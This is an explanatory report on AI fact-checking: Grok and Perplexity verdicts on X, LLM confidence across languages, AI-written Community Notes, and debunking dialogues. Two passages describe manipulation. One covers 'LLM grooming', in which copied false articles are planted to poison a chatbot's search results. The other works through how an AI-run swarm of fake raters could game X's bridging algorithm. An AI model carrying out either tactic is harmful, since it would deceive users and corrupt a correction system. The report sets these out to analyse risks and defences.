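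An AI can also reach a correct verdict through different reasoning from a human fact-checker's. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5's reasoning about scientific claims matched the human reasoning in only 19% of 158 cases, though in most of the others it was still rated relevant and sufficient. Different reasoning isn't necessarily worse, but it means that accurate verdicts are weak evidence that the explanations readers see are equally good.

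### Confidence and language

An AI checker also needs to withhold verdicts it is likely to get wrong. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, all of which professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false. They asked simple questions such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language, and also tried detailed instructions to act as a professional fact-checker. They measured how often each model gave a definite answer, as a sign of its confidence, and how often those answers were right.

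The weakest models gave definite answers most often. Llama-7B, a small model that is cheap to run, did so for as many as 88% of claims, but only about 60% of those answers were right. As many as 89% of GPT-4o's definite answers were right, but it gave them for fewer than 40% of claims. At those rates, Llama-7B would judge about 350 of 1,000 claims wrongly, while GPT-4o would judge about 44 wrongly and leave some 600 without a verdict.

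Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less able people overestimate their ability. They worry that small newsrooms will choose the cheapest models and get the most overconfident ones. At late-2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with the smallest models, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview, a reasoning model. When o1-preview gave a definite answer, it was about as accurate as GPT-4o, but it gave one for 72% of claims.

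Most models also did worse on claims about the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Five of them were 6–12% less accurate on these claims than on claims about richer countries, and several of the larger models gave 22–28% fewer definite answers. Among the four most common languages in the test, accuracy was up to 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English.

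None of these models could search the web, and all the claims date from before July 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. The study also provides little evidence on small languages. English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi account for 3,427 of the claims, while the other 43 languages average only 37 each. This gap is serious because most of the requests to Grok in *Asking Grok* were in languages other than English.

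### Grok and Perplexity on X

The best evidence about how people use AI verdicts comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*. They collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok or to a similar bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

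Professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so that is a fairer benchmark for the bots than 100%. Both bots fell significantly short of it, but only by 6 to 10 percentage points.

*Fact-check?* cites different figures from the same study, apparently from a later version with more posts. By these figures, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. If those figures hold up, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other.

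The two bots often disagreed with each other too. Their ratings matched on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one was badly wrong.

The low agreement among professionals also shows how hard it is to score an AI on disputed claims. Qazi and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out every claim with an intermediate rating such as "misleading" or "lacks context". Political arguments are often about such claims. When Usmanova and colleagues tested systems on climate claims and included a separate label for conflicting evidence, no system got more than 45% right. For such claims, a bot that sets out the evidence on each side may be more useful than one that gives a verdict.

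Grok's evidence is often hard to check. *Fact-check?* found that only 30.4% of a sample of its answers from early 2026 named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The study also found more agreement between bots than Renault and colleagues had. In a sample of several hundred verdicts, a Perplexity model with web search agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement is only a rough check on accuracy, as both bots may have relied on the same web pages.

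Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. But users from both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect, so a bot's reputation can limit how much its accurate fact-checks improve people's beliefs.

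*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that fact-checks by LLMs significantly changed people's trust in news even when the verdicts were wrong or inconclusive.

### Pictures and breaking news

Fact-checkers in 2026 have caught chatbots making many mistakes about pictures and videos. From February, Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about subjects it was fact-checking, just before it published each check and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Of the 33 it found before publication, 27 concerned a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

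Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these results. Its questions were also unusually hard, because it chose claims that its journalists thought worth investigating and asked about them before the answers were easy to find.

Like OpenAI, Google objected to Full Fact's use of a developer channel, and it also said the models were out of date. Google said the chatbot on the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them there. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. Developer versions are also not always worse than public ones, since Renault and colleagues found that the developer versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did.

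Professional fact-checks often helped the chatbots correct their answers. After Full Fact published its article about the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong gave the right answer. But when Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to correct their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, two other Gemini models still described it as real.

War makes these problems worse, because there are many new images and few people on the ground to verify them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) looked at about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found inaccurate and conflicting answers from Grok. One fake video of a destroyed airport had more than 6.8 million views. Grok has improved since then, but Full Fact found similar mistakes during the 2026 war with Iran.

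Grok could also be useful in that war when a local newsroom had already checked a claim. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that footage of the strike came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that Grok had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April.

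Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in those weeks, and some of them reached readers who do not know Persian through AI. It is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. If it closed, Grok would lose a source that no larger newsroom is clearly ready to replace. ASL19 does not report how many of Grok's answers were correct, and its examples favour cases in which Grok used its work.

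Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception, thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict.

### Planting false evidence

Propagandists can also supply bad evidence deliberately, through LLM grooming. Schroeder and colleagues suspect the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of doing this.

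Copying one article across many sites to create a synthetic consensus could be particularly effective against AI fact-checkers. Suppose a model searches for a rumour about a small town and finds eight pages, six of which are copies of one false article. If it treats the copies as six independent sources, the rumour will look well supported. The tactic should work best on obscure subjects, because a famous story will already have many reliable pages that crowd out the copies.

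Full Fact found a similar error, though nobody has shown that it was deliberate. One Gemini model falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

Chatbots are now fairly good at spotting foreign propaganda about better-known stories. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They put 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June, for example, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot spotted the falsehood.

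Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and people see those without choosing to consult a chatbot.

The test results are encouraging, but they cover only stories that journalists had already identified as false. They cannot show how chatbots would handle a planted story that journalists had not noticed, and a propagandist would hope to avoid notice.

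Some fact-checkers may be making the operator's job easier by blocking AI companies' software from their sites. If a fact-checker blocks a chatbot's search tool and the Pravda network allows it, the chatbot may find only the false version of a story. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Publishers can have good reasons to stop AI companies from taking their work without payment.

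### When one post in a hundred is false

A checker that would do well in most of these tests could still be a poor choice for scanning a whole platform. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1% are false, and the checker catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9,000 false posts and 49,500 that were not false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
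|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are correct, or about 15%, so a given warning is probably wrong. The software is correct for 95% of posts overall, but software that never flagged anything would be correct for 99%.

Because 990,000 of the posts are not false, even a small error rate on them can produce more wrong flags than there are false posts to find. For half its flags to be correct, the software can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of those 990,000 posts, and for 90% to be correct, at most 0.1%.

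This problem doesn't show up in tests built from fact-checkers' archives, because journalists mostly investigate claims they suspect are false. Qazi and colleagues drew their sample from 137,393 claims with clear verdicts, 91% of which were false. On a collection like that, more than 99% of the imaginary checker's flags would be right.

The wrong flags would also do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested a model that correctly identified 90% of false headlines, the same rate as in the example. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the model mislabelled as false.

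One remedy is to flag a post only if a second model agrees, but its benefit is limited because models do not make their mistakes independently. When Full Fact asked about the Artemis picture, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models all gave the same wrong answer. If a second, equally accurate model did make its mistakes independently, the two would correctly flag 8,100 posts and wrongly flag 2,475, so about 77% of the flags would be right. Human review is safer, but at ten minutes a post, checking all 58,500 flags would take 9,750 hours, or about six people working for a year.

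A checker that answers requests has an easier task, since users have already picked out the posts they doubt. *Fact-check?* found that Grok rated 51.4% of such posts as true when it gave a clear verdict, so roughly half may be false. If half are false, about 95% of the imaginary checker's "false" verdicts would be right, with no improvement in the software. The real figure would probably be lower, because posts that make people suspicious are likely to be harder to judge than the average post. Grok's mistakes also affect the estimate of how many are false.

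## Do AI-written notes win acceptance and arrive in time?

X shows a Community Note only after enough users have rated it helpful, including users who normally disagree with each other, while Grok's answers appear without such approval. AI-written notes can win this approval, and X displays far more notes than it did before it allowed AI writers. But most proposed notes never appear, and when one does, the post has usually done most of its spreading.

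### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

If a simple majority decided which notes to display, the larger political camp would always win. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes with support from people who usually disagree. Raters call each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this equation:

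rating ≈ baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The baseline is the same for every rating, and the rater term is higher for people who find most notes helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom, without being given anyone's politics. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative numbers closely match left-leaning raters and positive numbers right-leaning ones. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the equation predicts a better rating. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it is the only term that counts towards display.

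Suppose the baseline is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and X displays notes with a note term of at least 0.4. Eight left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and two right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Overall average | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bridging note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

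The partisan note's ratings fit a viewpoint of −0.5 and a note term of 0.2. For left-leaning raters, the equation gives 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for right-leaning raters it gives 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. The bridging note has a viewpoint of zero, so its note term equals its approval above the baseline, 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. X would display only the bridging note, although the partisan note has a higher average rating.

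In the real system, a note also effectively needs at least ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. Before AI writers joined, X displayed about a tenth of proposed notes.

### How people rate AI-written notes

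Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, on posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok gathered evidence, and an OpenAI model decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. X labelled the notes as AI-written. The writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

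Raters near the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. Left-leaning raters preferred AI notes by almost the same margin, but among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker's main equation shows how the advantage depends on a rater's viewpoint, v:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v².

The advantage of AI notes over human ones is 0.10 at a viewpoint of −0.5 and 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 it becomes negative, so the equation predicts that strongly right-leaning people will rate AI notes below human ones. The advantage among left-leaning people therefore helps AI notes less than it otherwise would, because a note needs support from both sides to appear.

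The overall preference for AI notes is also modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

The AI writer had its largest advantages on posts about health and medicine and about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It could not search for earlier copies of an image or detect the hidden watermarks that some AI companies put in their images. Full Fact also found chatbots weak on images and videos, so AI writers may be least useful against deepfakes.

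Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often called them argumentative or biased. But in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, raters said the post did not need a note, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI had often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The R Street Institute found the same weakness across X. In one case, an AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

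### Why X displayed fewer AI notes on the same posts

Although people rated Li and Bakker's AI notes more highly, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The main reason appears to be that the AI notes came later. Volunteers could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note received 51, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

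The algorithm pulls notes' scores towards zero, most strongly when they have few ratings. Suppose this pull is equivalent to ten extra ratings that each put the note term at zero, and that two notes' actual ratings alone would give each a note term of 0.5. If one note had 22 ratings, it would score 0.5 × 22/32 = 0.34, and if the other had 51, it would score 0.5 × 51/61 = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.4, X would display only the note with 51 ratings, even though raters liked both equally.

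To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. AI notes then scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18). They also passed the threshold slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that people like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but weak evidence that X would display more AI notes if both arrived at the same time.

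The R Street Institute's figures favour AI much more strongly, but much of the gap may come from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human notes. AI writers and volunteers choose different posts, though. For example, volunteers write many notes on cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers largely ignore. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study succeeded about twice as often as human notes across the platform.

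### X's own AI writer

Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they have a stake in the success they report, but X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check many of their figures. They report that one AI writer, built by their team, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of helpful notes, which X displays to everyone, while using only 22% of ratings.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as adding to human work, citing the 86% rise in daily helpful notes in the year after X admitted AI writers. Their figures suggest that AI has also replaced some human notes. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the change, there were 186 a year later. If X's writer still produced 52% of them, it accounted for about 97, leaving 89 from volunteers and other AI writers combined. This estimate is rough because the 52% comes from June and the 86% from September. Volunteers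 may be losing raters' attention to AI notes on the same posts rather than writing less, since the R Street Institute found their output fairly stable up to March.

AI accounts' share of displayed notes rose quickly. Soon after X opened the system to AI writers, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were producing 5–10% of displayed notes each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI accounts were producing 50.3%. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies election rumours and built her own AI note writer, found that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate the system. Indicator had thought hobbyists and researchers were behind the eight it counted.

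Users still decide which notes appear, which Li and colleagues consider the more important safeguard. But X's note-writing software now selects the post and writes the text for about half of the notes displayed. The software relies on Grok, so a persistent error or political slant in that one model could affect thousands of notes. DiResta points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, often amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. X has published the software's code and instructions, which makes deliberate interference easier to detect, though a change inside Grok would be harder to see.

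### What happens to a post after a note appears

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared. The difference between the two after the note appeared is the study's estimate of the note's effect.

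| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

A note can only prevent reposts that haven't happened yet. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 80% of them come before the note appears. A 46% cut in the remaining 200 prevents 92, or about 9% of the total. Slaughter and colleagues' two figures for reposts imply that a similar share, about three-quarters, come before the note.

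Early notes therefore reduce reposts much more than late ones. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours of a post reduced its total reposts by 24.9%, compared with 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours and 0.1% for those that took more than 47 hours. The notes that took more than 47 hours were followed by extra views and replies, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading.

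Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions in reposts when notes used simple language, although they caution that the language may not be the cause. Li and Bakker's AI notes required about a US tenth-grade reading level, compared with seventh grade for the human notes. Raters may rate detailed, well-sourced notes highly even when people scrolling past would find them harder to absorb.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, supports the main findings. Displaying a note reduced later reposts by 61.2% but total reposts by only 14.9%. The effect was weaker for political posts and for influential accounts, which are especially important in propaganda. On average, posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours,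 but the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%.

Neither study assigned notes at random, so unnoticed differences between the posts could explain part of the effect. But Slaughter and colleagues cite an experiment by X in which seeing a note made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading content. Earlier research was less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) mentions one study that found no effect on engagement and another in which accounts gained followers after receiving a note. The newer studies are more convincing because they followed individual posts before and after notes appeared.

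### Deletions and repeat offenders

Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. The 2026 study found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%, although most posts stay online with or without one. An earlier version of the research, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), reported that users deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

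Even people who delete a post may carry on as before. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, or an equivalent date for accounts whose notes X never displayed. The estimated effect of a first note on the number of posts they wrote was −0.1%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. The amount of misleading content they posted did not detectably fall either. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand, as judged by an AI model, wrote 10.2% more posts after a note. Notes may therefore limit the damage from one false post without stopping the account from posting others.

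### Where the hours go

AI writers find posts through feeds that X builds from users' questions to Grok and requests for notes. Until at least May 2025, X alerted its best human writers to a post only after five users had requested a note. Now a single request puts a post in one of the AI feeds, and a question to Grok can put it in the widest feed. Miller and colleagues measured the feeds over four weeks in June 2026.

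| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of all views on X | Share of posts with a helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 0.9% | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 2.4% | 52.5% |
| Extra large | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 5.0% | 70.3% |
| Widest | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 8.1% | 73.4% |

The widest feed covers posts that receive only 8.1% of views on X. Many of the remaining views are of posts that need no correction, such as holiday photographs and sports results, so this figure does not show how much false content AI writers miss. The last column is a better guide to coverage, though it counts only posts for which volunteers had already written a successful note.

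The median post is about three hours old when it enters the widest feed, although a tenth get there within nine minutes. An AI can then write a note very quickly, but the note still has to wait for ratings. In the R Street Institute's data, the median time from writing a note to a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. Adding medians from different studies gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a typical successful AI note might appear about nine hours after the post. That would be half the delay of 2022–2024, but still after most of the reposts.

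Faster AI models can do little to shorten the remaining delay, because most of it comes from waiting for users to flag posts and rate notes. X could display AI notes immediately and remove those that raters reject, but then the notes would do the most good before anyone had approved them. If AI notes had error rates like those in tests of chatbots, X would also show many false corrections to large audiences.

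### Too many notes for the raters

In the R Street Institute's study, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes never reached a decision, either because too few people had rated them or because their support was too one-sided. The institute identified 7,040 AI notes that were held back only by too few ratings, and estimated that raters would approve 6,193 of them. That would have more than doubled the number of AI notes displayed during the study.

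That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those people have already rated. Many of the neglected notes may be on obscure or confusing posts that raters chose to skip. But there is clearly a shortage of ratings. The institute calculated that people gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. At its estimate of a minute and a half per rating, volunteers spent nearly eight hours rating for each AI note displayed.

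Miller and colleagues designed their AI note writer to use fewer ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and passes only 17.1% of posts in the widest feed to the writing models. Other models then reject drafts that they predict raters will dislike. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it seems certain to fail.

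These savings reduce coverage. The widest feed includes 73.4% of the posts with helpful human notes, but only 55.8% remain after the first model makes its selection. Over the four weeks, X's writer had notes displayed on roughly 3,600 posts, or about 130 a day. A system built to reach agreement with the fewest ratings will also tend to avoid divisive political claims, because notes on them use up many ratings and often fail.

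In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved the notes. But only 1.8% became helpful notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters, half the number it effectively needed, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version rated the next. However, 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so even a low success rate adds some coverage.

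### Notes in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections tested both X's system and Meta's. About two weeks before the vote, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported on a new study which found that X's notes had missed the vast majority of false claims about the elections, including claims that Musk had promoted. This is consistent with the 86% rise in helpful notes, because X can display many more notes than before and still leave most election falsehoods without one, especially if raters cannot agree on them.

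Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, examined the first nationwide American vote since Meta ended its fact-checking programme there. Meta's notes reached politicians' posts, which the old programme had exempted. This is a gain, because many false claims come from politicians. But some notes did not check a fact, and volunteers behaved differently from professionals. Meta compares its notes with the old programme by counting them, and this count therefore exaggerates how many false claims the notes correct. The studies of reposts and deletions all concern X, so they cannot show whether Meta's notes have similar effects.

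### When agreement and truth differ

People who disagree about politics can still agree on something false or remain divided over something true. The best evidence that helpful notes are usually accurate is a study cited by Miller and colleagues, in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes predate AI writers and concern a subject with plenty of published evidence.

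X trains one version of Grok on what people have found helpful in the past, and it uses predicted or actual approval to select drafts and delete notes. Li and colleagues feared that under these conditions a model would learn to sound neutral and well sourced without being right. Li and Bakker's data offer some reason for concern. Raters preferred the AI's sources and tone, but 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 22.6% for human notes. That difference is too small to mean much, but critical raters were no less likely to call AI notes incorrect than human ones.

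True notes can fail because one side refuses to accept them. DiResta writes that Donald Trump's movement has come to hold as an article of faith that American elections are rigged and that journalists and fact-checkers lie about it. Suppose left-leaning raters give an accurate note on ballot counting an average of 1 and right-leaning raters give it 0. The note would receive the same low score as the partisan note in the example above, however good its evidence.

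*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when users requested notes in 2024 and early 2025, before AI writers arrived, political posts were less likely than others to receive one. AI may help a little. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. Careful wording may partly explain the difference, but AI writers may also have chosen political claims that were easier to settle.

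### How a swarm could manipulate the ratings

Bridging makes crude vote-rigging difficult because a note needs support from raters with opposing viewpoints. A thousand fake accounts that all praised left-leaning notes would be classed as left-leaning, and their support alone would not get a note displayed. But an AI swarm could have some accounts rate notes as committed conservatives do, and others as committed progressives do, for months until the algorithm assigned them opposite viewpoints. Both groups could then agree on the few notes that mattered to the operator, and the algorithm would count this as real agreement between the two sides.

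In the example with ten raters, two fake conservatives who called the partisan note helpful would raise its average rating on the right from 0 to 0.5 and its note term from 0.2 to 0.45, so X would display it. Hiding a good note could be even easier. A single fake conservative who rejected the bridging note would lower its average on the right from 0.75 to 0.5 and its note term from 0.45 to about 0.33. Real notes often have dozens of ratings, so an operator would need more accounts, but only enough to outvote the smaller of the two camps.

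De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. X has some protection against this. Contributors must have no recent rule violations, and they need a good record as raters before they can write notes. These requirements work better against careless operators than patient ones, because an LLM can imitate a conservative or progressive rater for months at little cost. Requiring proof that each rater is a different person would be a stronger defence, but it could discourage volunteers, and the system already has too few.

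The system's openness helps both researchers who look for manipulation and people who attempt it. Researchers can search the published ratings for accounts that suddenly begin to agree, but X releases data on notes' status only after 48 hours, when most posts have finished spreading. Anyone who runs an AI writer with a strong enough record can see ratings of its notes as they arrive, grouped by raters' viewpoints. If that person also controlled fake raters, they would know which group was holding a note back and which fake raters to use.

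## Do corrections change what people believe and do?

A displayed Community Note slows the spread of a false post, but the account that posted it usually behaves the same afterwards. Conversations with an AI have weakened false beliefs in several experiments, and in one the effect lasted at least two months. Short AI fact-checks have had mixed results. There is much less evidence that any kind of correction changes how people vote, what they share or whether they get vaccinated.

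### The original debunking experiments

Debunking dialogues began with a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which participants argued with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they had named themselves. Before the conversation, an AI summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants who gave a rating of at least 50. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. After the conversations, both groups rated their sentences again.

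In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In another, the difference was 12.3 points. In the first of these, 27.4% of the debunking group ended with a belief score below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers followed up with these participants after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

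The method also reduced belief in current political conspiracy theories, by 10.6 points for those about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for those about COVID-19. Among people who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview, the estimated fall was only 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range of almost zero to more than 11. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the AI did not significantly reduce their belief. However, this group was too small to show that the method reliably leaves true beliefs intact.

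*Science*, which published the study, later issued a formal warning about its data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that the corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in September 2026, the number of believers in the main analyses drops from 2,190 to 2,044, but belief still falls by an average of about 20% and the effect lasts two months.

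Replication by other researchers gives further reason to trust the finding that AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the review that questioned alarm about online misinformation, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

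### Which parts of the conversation matter

The AI in these conversations offers evidence, but it is also polite, attentive and apparently neutral. In *Just the Facts* (November 2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed these features one at a time to see which mattered. They ran two experiments, one using GPT-4 and the other GPT-5.2, with a total of 2,193 American believers.

| Model | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
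|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | Participants rate their belief before describing their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | The statement they rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
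| GPT-4 | AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversation about something unrelated (control) | 1.4 |

Of the GPT-4 versions, only the one without facts and reasoning had a clearly weaker effect. It still told participants that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 11 September to think about the victims and rescuers. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

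Even the 3.8-point fall may overstate how much the AI can lower belief without facts. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and in the GPT-5.2 experiment belief fell by 1.4 points without any debunking. The GPT-4 experiment had no such control group. If belief there would also have fallen by 1.4 points without debunking, the standard dialogue lowered it by about 9.5 points and the version without facts by about 2.4. Evidence and reasoning would account for about three-quarters of the effect.

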